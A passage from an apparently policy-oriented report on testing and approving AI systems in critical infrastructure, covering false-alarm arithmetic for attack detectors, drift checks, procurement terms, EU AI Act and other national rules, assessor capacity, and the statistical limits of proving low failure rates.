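The fallback limit can be looser than the acceptance limit. For example, the distributor has a fallback limit of 5% and an acceptance limit of 3.5%. When the error is between the two, staff should keep more spare capacity.

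### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with excellent test results can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose one that watches a pumping station for attacks catches 99% of them and gives a false alarm in 1% of normal time windows. One window in 10,000 contains an attack. In a million windows:

- 100 contain an attack, and the detector catches 99.
- 999,900 are normal, and the detector gives 9,999 false alarms.
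- The share of alarms that are correct is 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999), or about 1%.

In general, if p is the share of windows with an attack, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

Share of alarms that are correct = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

Reducing false alarms has much more effect than catching every attack, which would hardly change the result because nearly all the alarms come from normal windows. Blakely (2026) notes in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* that a detector deciding every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. The table applies that pace to the pumping station and assumes that detection stays at 99%, although a stricter alarm threshold usually misses more attacks.

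| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.3 | 50% |

The operator should use these figures to decide what the detector may do by itself. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, there are 101 false alarms for every real one. If the detector could shut down the pumps, it would do so wrongly about 29 times a day. Automatic action is worthwhile only if acting on a real alarm prevents more than about 101 times the loss that one false action causes. Saving extra records or taking a second reading could meet that test, but stopping the water supply almost certainly would not. The operator should let the detector take actions that do little damage when wrong and leave the shutdown to staff.

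Even 29 alarms a day may overload operators. If each takes ten minutes to check, that is almost five hours of work. Requiring a second detector with the same error rates to agree before raising an alarm would increase the share of correct alarms to about 50%, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. They might not be, because one faulty pressure sensor could set off both.

Security teams already work with alerts that rarely turn out to be real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

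Operators can therefore set the detector to raise only as many false alarms as staff can handle, then measure how many attacks it catches. Blakely tested 11 detectors this way, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, on a simulated chemical process and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged.

| Disturbance and type of detector | Simulator | Real plant |
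|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in flow, classical statistics | 100% | 6% |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts, classical statistics | 100% | 100% |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts, neural network | 100% | 10% |
| Replay of old readings, any type | 0% | 0% |

The two processes differ, so simulation may not have caused the gap. Even so, an operator should not approve a detector for its own plant based on results from elsewhere. No detector found replayed readings at this setting, so the operator needs another protection against them, such as a separate sensor that the attacker cannot reach.

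### Watching for drift

Approval rests on test results that become less relevant as the plant changes. CISA's example of a monitored maintenance system uses statistical process control, a factory method for noticing when a measurement leaves its usual range. One version, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would look harmless one at a time:

New total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's error − reference value)

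Suppose the hypothetical forecaster's normal error is 2.5% at the substations where staff use it. The distributor sets the reference value at 3.0%, halfway between the normal error and its 3.5% limit, and investigates when the total passes 1.5.

| Week | Average error | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.4% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.3% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.4% | 1.7 |

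The total triggers an investigation in week 6, although no single week reached 3.5%. Staff then compare the forecaster's error with the old method's over the same weeks. If both methods got worse, the weather was probably hard to predict, but if only the forecaster did, it has probably drifted.

If the error at 10 of 360 substations jumps from 2.5% to 12%, the network average rises by only about 0.3 points, so the distributor should also run the calculation for each substation. The threshold for these calculations should be higher, because even if each of the 360 charts gave only one false alarm every ten years, staff would have 36 a year to check.

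Some outcomes arrive too late for this method. A water company may wait years to learn whether its pump predictions were right, so it can watch for changes in the inputs instead. The population stability index compares the share of cases in each band at training with the share now:

Index = Σ (share now − share at training) × ln(share now ÷ share at training)

Suppose 40% of the pumps in the training data were under 10 years old, 40% were 10 to 20 and 20% were older. If the shares are now 25%, 35% and 40%, the index is about 0.22. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth investigating and one above 0.25 is a large change. The index does not measure harm, so it is better used as a reason to test again than as an automatic trigger for the fallback.

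### Changes, retesting and incidents

Operators should decide in advance which changes reopen the decision. The distributor's list might be:

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Staff retrain the model | Repeat every acceptance test on data the developers have not seen |
| The weather supplier changes its method | Repeat the accuracy and fault tests; run the new feed in shadow first |
| A software update leaves the model file unchanged | Check that the same inputs give the same forecasts, on time |
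| A large customer connects to a substation | Use the old method there until new records allow a test |
| Another operator reports a new failure or attack | Add a test that imitates it |

An update can improve one measure and worsen another. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) studied an industrial attack detector that learns normal behaviour and flags departures from it. The same change to the model either lowered its average precision (how well it ranks attacks above normal records) from 0.573 to 0.452 or raised it to 0.593, depending on how the researchers set the reference for normal operation. The detector could get better at predicting normal readings without detecting attacks better, and its alarm thresholds could be unsound even when its ranking improved. Testers should therefore recheck the alarms as well as the accuracy after an update.

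CISA advises operators to keep refining models with new OT data, but each refined model must be tested again, which also requires fresh data. For a stable system, retraining when checks detect drift makes more sense than retraining on a fixed schedule.

After the AI fails in service and staff switch to the fallback, they need to save the inputs, outputs and model version before anyone restarts the software. CISA wants incident plans to cover both attacks on the AI and ordinary failures, since the two can look alike at first. If staff restore a backup, they should check that it dates from before any tampering.

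A model's outputs can remain in other systems after the model is withdrawn. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, held a workshop on a pilot that would use generative AI to fill gaps in old equipment records. Its *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that users should be able to tell authoritative data from AI inferences and see what the system changed and why. If records were labelled this way, an operator that withdrew the model could find and recheck every entry the model had added.

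### Buying as a decision point

Most infrastructure operators buy AI rather than build it, according to Buckley, so their best chance to demand evidence is before they sign the contract, but many buyers don't use it. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), which reports on a half-day workshop of vendors, buyers and lawyers from several sectors, says that buyers rarely requested model cards, mostly because they did not know how to interpret them. It also says that vendors often switched on AI inside products customers already had, sometimes without telling them and frequently without contract terms covering it. One workshop cannot establish how common these problems are, but they match the findings of the Australian interviews on unapproved AI.

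The distributor could ask for these terms:

| Term | What it should say |
|---|---|
| Test evidence | The vendor supplies full results, including failures, for the version on sale, and lets the distributor run its own tests |
| Notice of changes | The vendor gives eight weeks' notice of a new model and keeps the old one available until the distributor has tested it |
| Control of AI features | New AI features arrive switched off; the distributor can disable any of them without losing the rest of the product |
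| Incidents | The vendor reports known failures promptly and preserves the records needed to investigate them |
| Exit | The distributor can export its data and logs when the contract ends |

The notice period has to be longer than the operator's own tests take, because two weeks' notice is little use if shadow running takes six. Urgent security fixes cannot wait that long, so the distributor might install them at once and keep using the old method until it has finished the most important tests. CISA adds that cloud contracts should state who is responsible for AI security, incident response and audits.

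Buckley suggests that vendors and buyers could save money by reusing assurance evidence. Reuse works well for facts about the product, such as where its training data came from, but less well for accuracy, as Blakely's results from two plants suggest. A small operator may lack the bargaining power to get all these terms, but it can still refuse to switch on a feature it has been unable to test.

### What operators have done in practice

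Few public cases show a test result changing, limiting or stopping a deployment.

The fullest record comes from railways, in France's trial of AI video surveillance around the 2024 Olympics. The trial used software to detect events such as abandoned objects and people entering forbidden areas.

During the Games, the national railway SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects, of which 168 were false. Another 81 correctly identified harmless items such as cleaning equipment, which left 21 relevant alerts. Detection of intruders worked much better. SNCF did not use the software at stations that had no staff who could respond in time. The Paris police, who took part in the same trial, dropped fall detection before live use because the software had confused people who had fallen with objects of a similar size in early tests.

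France's Sénat found the trial's results too limited and patchy to justify either making the technology permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to extend the trial.

SNCF has also taken part in a test, similar to shadow running, of software designed to link abandoned luggage to its owner. According to the project description quoted in a complaint by the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net (2024), staff would not act on the alerts, which would be used only to calculate the software's performance afterwards.

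In other cases, the operator's decision is known, but not whether a test led to it. The Press and Journal reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, ended the part of a camera trial that estimated passengers' age and gender. Either privacy objections or poor accuracy could explain that decision. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, from California's grid operator, CAISO, describes a pilot in which the AI only advises and staff make the final decision. Any further uses will need testing, review and executive approval. CAISO set these limits in advance, so they reflect cautious design rather than a failed test.

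The UK nuclear sandboxes examined proposals and mock cases, not release decisions. Operators have little reason to publicise a system they rejected, and they have security reasons not to, so the public record probably understates how often tests stop a project. A new observatory may help a little. It tracks AI risk and adoption in company annual reports, with a focus on critical infrastructure (Whittaker, *How do UK companies report on AI adoption, risks and harms?*), but those reports seldom discuss individual tests.

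### Reporting incidents

Operators could learn what to test from each other's failures in service, but only if someone collects reports of them. In the UK, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would reform the existing reporting rules for essential services. It had reached report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, according to the parliamentary research office POST, and Buckley still described it as a bill on 30 November.

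PauseAI UK argued in evidence from January 2026 that the reporting criteria would miss important AI failures. The criteria measure an incident by its effects, such as the number of users affected, the duration and the area. Suppose a low forecast from the hypothetical distributor's model cuts off one village for an hour. The incident may be too small to report, even if nine other distributors use the same model.

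The group proposed three changes:

- A new type of failure involving autonomous or adaptive machine learning would count towards an incident's significance, even if staff prevented the harm.
- Incident reports would give details of any such system involved.
- The national incident response team would pass the technical information to the AI Security Institute within 72 hours.

A campaign group made these suggestions to a parliamentary committee, and they were not government policy. The flag for machine learning is the easiest to defend because it adds little work to a report operators already have to write. "New type of failure" is harder to apply because an operator cannot know which failures others have seen. PauseAI UK expects regulators to share a register of known failures and wants operators to report when in doubt. Staff may also not notice that AI was involved, especially if a forecast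 passed through a spreadsheet before anyone acted on it.

Buckley also wants AI included in existing incident reporting, but argues that the Bill is not the right law for governing AI and prefers to work through sector regulators. The two positions differ more on the legal route than on the need for the information. In March 2026, an MP asked how the AI Security Institute systematically learns of AI incidents in infrastructure. The minister's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described cooperation with AI developers and advice to government departments, but did not name a channel for operators to report incidents.

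### The decision on the forecaster

The hypothetical distributor's reviewer tests the proposed split on new records. The forecaster's average error is 2.5% at the 360 substations where it passed, and the old method's is 5.1% at the 40 rural ones. The overall error is about 2.8%, no substation exceeds 8%, and the forecasts also meet the limits for peak days and delivery. The senior manager signs this decision:

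| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Version 4 for next-day planning at 360 substations |
| Excluded sites | The old method at the 40 rural substations; the planning spreadsheet blocks version 4's figures for them |
| Spare capacity | About three times the average error at each substation, and at least 9% on cold evenings in case of false weather data |
| Return to the old method | Conditions outside the validated range, or an average error above 5% over seven days |
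| Drift checks | Weekly, for the network and for each substation |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or when staff retrain the model |

In a heatwave like the one on record, the old method's error would be about 6%, so the control room would either need about 18% spare capacity or have to postpone repairs.

If the distributor has also adopted the two-point limit on the gap between rural and other substations, the split breaks that limit, because the gap is 2.6 points. For the manager, a 12-month exception to the limit, recorded with the reviewer's comments, is a better choice than using the old method everywhere. The old method would close the gap, but it would make forecasts worse at 360 substations without improving them at any rural one. During the exception, the data scientists have to find out why the rural forecasts are poor and submit a new version for testing.

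## Who requires the assessment, and who carries it out?

The hypothetical distributor set its own limits, chose its own reviewer and signed its own decision. In most countries, it could lawfully have done much less. Operators have many binding duties to keep their services safe and secure, but few of those duties mention AI, and most documents that do are advisory.

| Place | Binding | Advice |
|---|---|---|
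| EU | The AI Act, for AI with a safety role in certain infrastructure, from December 2027 | Commission guidelines; technical standards |
| US | Sector rules, such as security standards for the high-voltage grid | NIST's risk framework; CISA's December 2025 guidance |
| UK | Sector law and licences, such as nuclear site licences | Regulators' AI guidance; the 2025 assurance roadmap |
| India | Testing and certification of telecoms equipment | A fairness standard for AI |
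| Australia | Risk management programmes for critical infrastructure | Security agencies' guidance on AI |

A contract can make voluntary guidance binding. No law requires a supplier to follow NIST's framework, but the distributor can require it in the purchase contract.

### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk in the EU

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of its Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecoms networks. Railway equipment comes under separate rail law, which the EU plans to update with matching requirements for AI.

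Whether a system is high-risk therefore depends mainly on what counts as a "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, rewrote the definition. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only improves efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

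An AI system that stops a pump before a pipe bursts clearly qualifies. The hypothetical forecaster is harder to classify. Its purpose is to plan repairs, but a forecast that is 9% too low could contribute to a power cut if the distributor's spare capacity and protection equipment both fell short, and a power cut could endanger someone who uses a ventilator at home. If every error that might contribute to a power cut counted, almost any planning software at an electricity company would be high-risk, and legislators changed the definition to avoid that kind of overreach. The distributor could reasonably conclude that the forecaster is not high-risk, but it should write down its reasons and review them if the forecaster starts to trigger switching.

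The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), they cover human oversight and interconnected systems, both of which matter to the forecaster.

### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The distributor's existing tests would provide much of the evidence if the forecaster were high-risk.

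| Requirement | Matching test of the forecaster |
|---|---|
| An appropriate level of accuracy, with the figures in the instructions for use | Average error on unseen data, overall and at each substation |
| Resilience to errors and faults, for example through backup plans | Missing meters, a frozen weather feed and the switch to the old method |
| For systems that keep learning in service, protection against biased outputs that distort later inputs | None, because the model stays fixed between versions |
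| Security suited to the risks, including measures against poisoned data and manipulated inputs | Altered training records and false temperatures |

The article sets no pass marks, so a provider has to decide what level of accuracy is "appropriate" and defend that choice. The distributor's calculation linking forecast error to spare capacity would therefore be more useful to the provider than the 3% figure alone.

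Most of the Act's rules on bias are in Article 10, which deals with data. The 2026 changes also let more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health records, to look for harmful bias. They may do this only if other data would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This permission does not create a new duty to test.

### Who checks conformity in the EU

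The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. For the infrastructure uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can require an outside assessor (a "notified body").

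National authorities can investigate afterwards, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But in most cases, nobody independent will have examined the system before staff start to rely on it.

An operator that builds its own high-risk system is the provider and has all these duties. An operator that buys a system is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

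Operators could become providers by accident when they use language models. A water company that turns a general-purpose model into a safety component takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, suppliers of language models and agent platforms should consistently rule out high-risk uses in their documents and contracts if they want to avoid the high-risk duties. Many suppliers will probably do so, which would leave the water company with all the duties of a provider and no legal right to the supplier's help.

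### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and pressure equipment. The European Union said it delayed the duties because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

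Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. A water company that installs a controller in January 2028 might therefore not have to meet the requirements, as long as the manufacturer sold the first unit of that model in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. This gives manufacturers a reason to sell early and to avoid redesigns, including those that would make a system safer. It is unclear whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

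### How far the standards have got

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first checks that the standard reflects the law and then lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

The standards were originally due in April 2025, but the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, with delivery projected for the second half of that year, according to a presentation from the Council of the EU. To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well. They would deal with comments from the consultation in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development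 of Standards* (2025). The first users may therefore have to use standards with problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard, which covers quality management. It has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, so it gives the distributor no figure for how many missing meters a forecaster should tolerate. Separate standards are meant to cover accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Until the Commission lists them, providers have to make their own case that they comply with Article 15.

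Two other standards are not specific to the Act. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and outside bodies can certify a company against it. EN 304 223, from the European telecoms standards body ETSI, is a baseline security standard for AI with 13 principles that run from design to end of life. A vendor could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and still sell a forecaster with a 9% error at rural substations, because the auditor examines how the company manages AI, not how well a particular model forecasts.

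### The United States: voluntary AI guidance and binding sector rules

NIST's risk framework has four functions. For the forecaster, "govern" would mean naming the manager who signs, "map" would mean describing the intended use and whom a bad forecast could harm, "measure" would cover the tests, and "manage" would cover the decision and later monitoring. NIST is still revising the framework, which it describes as voluntary and not specific to any sector.

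A "profile" adapts the framework to a particular setting. On 7 April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced that NIST would develop one for critical infrastructure. It is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and explain their needs to suppliers. The note emphasises adversarial robustness throughout a system's life, rigorous testing, and designs that fail safely or lose performance gradually. One of its examples is a plant monitor hardened against manipulated inputs and watched for conditions "outside verified regions of validity", which is close to the idea of a validated range.

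The note is a two-page plan without test methods or thresholds. NIST's *Super intelligence* page still linked to it on 30 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a draft profile since. In the meantime, operators can use two other NIST drafts. One is a four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI evaluations, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The other is a revised OT security guide, which NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) says will give more attention to water systems, freight rail and cloud connections.

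The executive orders of 2026 add few requirements for utilities. Executive Order 14409, from June, sets up classified government tests of the cyber capabilities of frontier models. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before releasing them to "trusted partners", which can include infrastructure companies. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A utility with early access might learn that a model has dangerous hacking skills, but not whether it can follow the utility's switching rules. A September order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change its legal definition, according to *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

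New audit duties for frontier AI companies do not apply to utilities either. For example, an Illinois law will require large model developers to have annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

Each infrastructure sector has its own binding rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability and security standards for the high-voltage grid, which become mandatory in the US once the federal energy regulator approves them. Where technically feasible, operators of the most important control systems must test changes in a copy of the system before putting them into service. That test checks whether security controls, such as passwords and firewalls, still work, so an AI update could pass it and make worse predictions than before. The standards also generally exclude local distribution networks, so they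 would not cover many of the hypothetical distributor's substations.

The US Energy Department's guide to cloud security, published on 1 December 2026, is voluntary and mentions NERC's security standards only once, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026). By contrast, water companies that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their systems, including electronic systems. They must certify to the federal government every five years that they have done so, but no outsider has to repeat the assessment.

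A sector regulator can go further without a new AI law. For example, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI. It includes sections on testing, vendors, resilience and independent challenge. An energy or water regulator could write a similar framework for its inspectors.

### The United Kingdom: regulation by sector

The UK has no general AI law, so an operator's duties depend on its sector. They are strictest for nuclear operators, which need a licence and must justify safety to ONR whether or not they use AI. In the energy sector, Ofgem has issued guidance on AI and holds voluntary sessions such as its AI Reg Lab. At the session in February 2026, an energy company and its innovation partner discussed their pilot with Ofgem and independent experts. Ofgem has committed to publishing findings from each session, which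 lets other companies learn from them.

Cybersecurity rules from 2018 require operators of essential services to manage risks to their networks and information systems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to more companies that operators depend on, including data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT. A vendor that hosts an operator's AI might come under the extended rules, but the rules would cover the security and continuity of its service more than the accuracy of its model.

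In techUK's November 2026 paper, which favours sector regulators over the Bill for governing AI, Buckley sets out four priorities for government:

- Map where operators use AI and who is responsible for it.
- Work with industry on criteria for when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards.
- Have regulators publish shared expectations for AI assurance, so that suppliers do not face a different set in each sector.
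- Treat procurement staff as people who make decisions about AI governance, and support certification for assurance professionals.

The map should come first, because a regulator cannot require an assessment of a system it does not know about.

### India and Australia

In India, manufacturers can sell many types of telecoms equipment only after designated laboratories have tested them and the Telecommunication Engineering Centre has certified them. The centre also wrote the AI fairness standard described earlier, but planned to make that assessment voluntary. A network operator may therefore have to buy a certified router but can choose whether anyone tests the AI that allocates capacity among districts. The existing laboratories and certificates would make it easy for India to require AI tests later.

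Australia regulates how operators manage risk. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, operators of many electricity, water and other assets must keep a written risk management programme and submit a board-approved annual report. The programme has to cover hazards such as cyber attacks and supplier failures. An AI system that creates such a hazard belongs in the programme, but the operator decides how to test the system.

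### Who does the testing

Because few laws name an assessor, operators mostly choose their own.

| Who tests | What they do well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Tests on the operator's own data and equipment, as often as necessary | Shares the operator's deadlines and assumptions |
| Vendor | Can inspect the model and its training data, and correct faults | Wants to make the sale; may not know the site |
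| Certification body | Compares a company or product with a written standard | Can be only as good as the standard; its customer pays the fee |
| Laboratory | Runs attacks or hardware tests that need special skills and equipment | Usually studies a copy of the system, for a short time |
| Regulator | Can demand evidence and, in some sectors, refuse permission | Often lacks AI specialists and seldom runs tests itself |

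No single type of assessor in the table could assess the whole forecaster. Only the vendor of a purchased model can say what went into its training data. The distributor holds the only meter records that reveal the rural error, and a laboratory could test the link that carries the weather data. The distributor's independent reviewer would then need to combine the results.

Public bodies are adding some assessment capacity. In the UK, the National Physical Laboratory has opened a Centre for AI Measurement. By 2 August 2027, every EU country must be running at least one AI regulatory sandbox, where companies can test new systems under a regulator's supervision.

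### Are there enough assessors?

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market. They generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added (roughly, sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) in 2024, or about £1.9 million each. Independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of this market. The figures cover every sector, so they do not show how many of the companies could test AI in an electricity substation.

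DSIT estimates that the UK's AI assurance market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the UK removes barriers to AI adoption. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. Because the estimate assumes favourable conditions, it is a poor basis for planning how many assessors would be available if a new law required assessments.

Skills are the most obvious shortage. Assurance companies struggle to find people who combine knowledge of machine learning, law, ethics and standards, according to techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, and infrastructure assessors also need to understand the plant. A government-backed consortium is working towards professional certification, probably starting with AI auditors. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step* concludes from a series of webinars that safety-critical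 sectors want independent assurance, but that no profession can yet deliver it credibly. Some of techUK's members would benefit from a larger market, though the conclusion also reflects poorly on those that already sell assurance.

Assessors need access to the model and its data, which vendors may refuse. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Where the Act does not apply, operators have to negotiate information and access themselves.

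### Should independent assessment be compulsory?

Customers of an electricity or water network usually cannot switch to another one, so they cannot reward an operator that tests its AI more carefully. A power cut also harms people and businesses who had no say in the decision to use the AI. These are standard reasons for regulating a monopoly, and they apply to its software as much as to its cables. A legal duty to test AI would also help small operators, because a vendor can ignore one customer's request for test results more easily than the same request from every customer.

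Some evidence suggests that operators respond to legal duties. Computer Weekly reports that in Bridewell's 2026 survey of UK infrastructure organisations, regulation had overtaken cyber threats as the main driver of cybersecurity spending. The survey measured spending, not safety, but operators would probably respond to legal duties on AI assurance in the same way.

The main practical objection is that a duty to assess could take effect before there are standards to assess against or enough people to do the work. EU legislators postponed requirements partly because the standards were not ready. Suppose a country has 500 operators with four AI systems each, and an outside assessment of each system takes 30 working days. That is 60,000 days of work, enough to occupy about 300 assessors for a year of 200 working days. If the country had only 50 assessors, operators would wait years or turn to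 people who did little more than check the paperwork.

Supporters of voluntary practice also argue that one set of rules cannot suit a reactor, a reservoir and a telephone network. This is a good argument against detailed technical requirements in a general law, but a much weaker one against binding duties. UK nuclear regulation, for example, is compulsory and specific to its sector, and ONR found that this regulation could accommodate the AI proposals it examined. techUK's preference for sector regulators is therefore compatible with compulsory assessment, although its paper puts more weight on shared expectations and better procurement.

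An assessor chosen and paid by the operator has a reason to keep its customer happy, even under a compulsory scheme. The Federation of American Scientists raises a related concern about Executive Order 14409, which lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for frontier models and decide which models meet it. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, should assess the evaluation standards. Infrastructure regulators could apply this idea by appointing the assessor themselves and recovering the cost from the operator.

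The best option for most countries is to make assurance compulsory, with requirements that depend on the consequences of failure. Every operator would keep an inventory, written limits and test records for its AI, and the regulator could ask to see them. Outside assessment would be compulsory only for systems that act on equipment and could cause serious harm before anyone noticed. If one in ten of the 2,000 systems in the example met those criteria, the country would need about 30 assessors instead of 300. The hypothetical forecaster would need only its in-house reviewer. If the distributor later let software switch circuits by itself, the regulator would send an outside assessor.

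## How much does a passed assessment prove?

Any assessor can run only a limited number of tests, so a system that passes all of them may still fail in service. The assessor can use statistics to put an upper limit on the system's failure rate, but only if the tests resemble real use and their results do not depend on one another.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers then look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

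1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n

The rule of three gives this upper limit at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of 3%.

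| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 82 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8,200 years |

If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, so showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials. Good systems can also fail such a test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore chooses the number of test cases to limit both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

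The upper limit is not the most likely failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using cautious limits in later decisions can make those decisions worse. For example, after 100 trials of an AI system without a failure, an operator that took the 3% upper limit as the expected failure rate might keep an old method that fails 2% of the time, even if the AI fails much less often.

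### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aircraft designers often have to keep the chance of a catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test this for a ten-hour flight. A system that just met the target would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure in a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

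Even when faults are corrected as they are found, showing very high reliability takes too much testing, because the frequent faults appear early and the rare ones remain. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

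They also calculated what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who starts with no other knowledge, the chance that a system with t₀ hours of clean operation will run for another t hours without failing is:

Chance of no failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

Very reliable software may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People knew this from using many copies over many years, and someone who has to approve a new system doesn't have that evidence.

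Most AI in infrastructure does not need to be as reliable as flight controls, and much of it works slowly. Butler and Finelli point out that very slow systems are an exception if testers can run them quickly. A system that takes one input a day could be shown to meet even the aircraft target in about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The hypothetical distributor's forecaster is this kind of system, and a computer could produce 30,000 days of forecasts quickly. But the distributor does not have 30,000 days of real weather and demand data to test it on, so data limits the testing far more than computing time does.

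### What other evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) suggests combining this knowledge with test results through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable case consistent with that evidence.

Suppose design reviews justify a confidence of θ that a system's failure rate is at most a = 1 in 100,000, and the operator needs to show that it is at most b = 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable case, a good system fails at rate a and a bad one at a rate just above b, where tests are least likely to expose it. After n clean trials:

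Confidence that the rate is at most b = θ(1 − a)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

If θ is 90%, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 8,300 clean trials. If θ is 50%, it takes about 32,700, which is more than the rule of three requires. Earlier evidence therefore reduces the testing needed only if it is strong, and a developer's good record may not be strong enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if all ten of a developer's earlier systems met a target and the assessor knows nothing else, the next one has an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. Somebody must also have shown that those ten systems met the target, which raises the same problem of proof.

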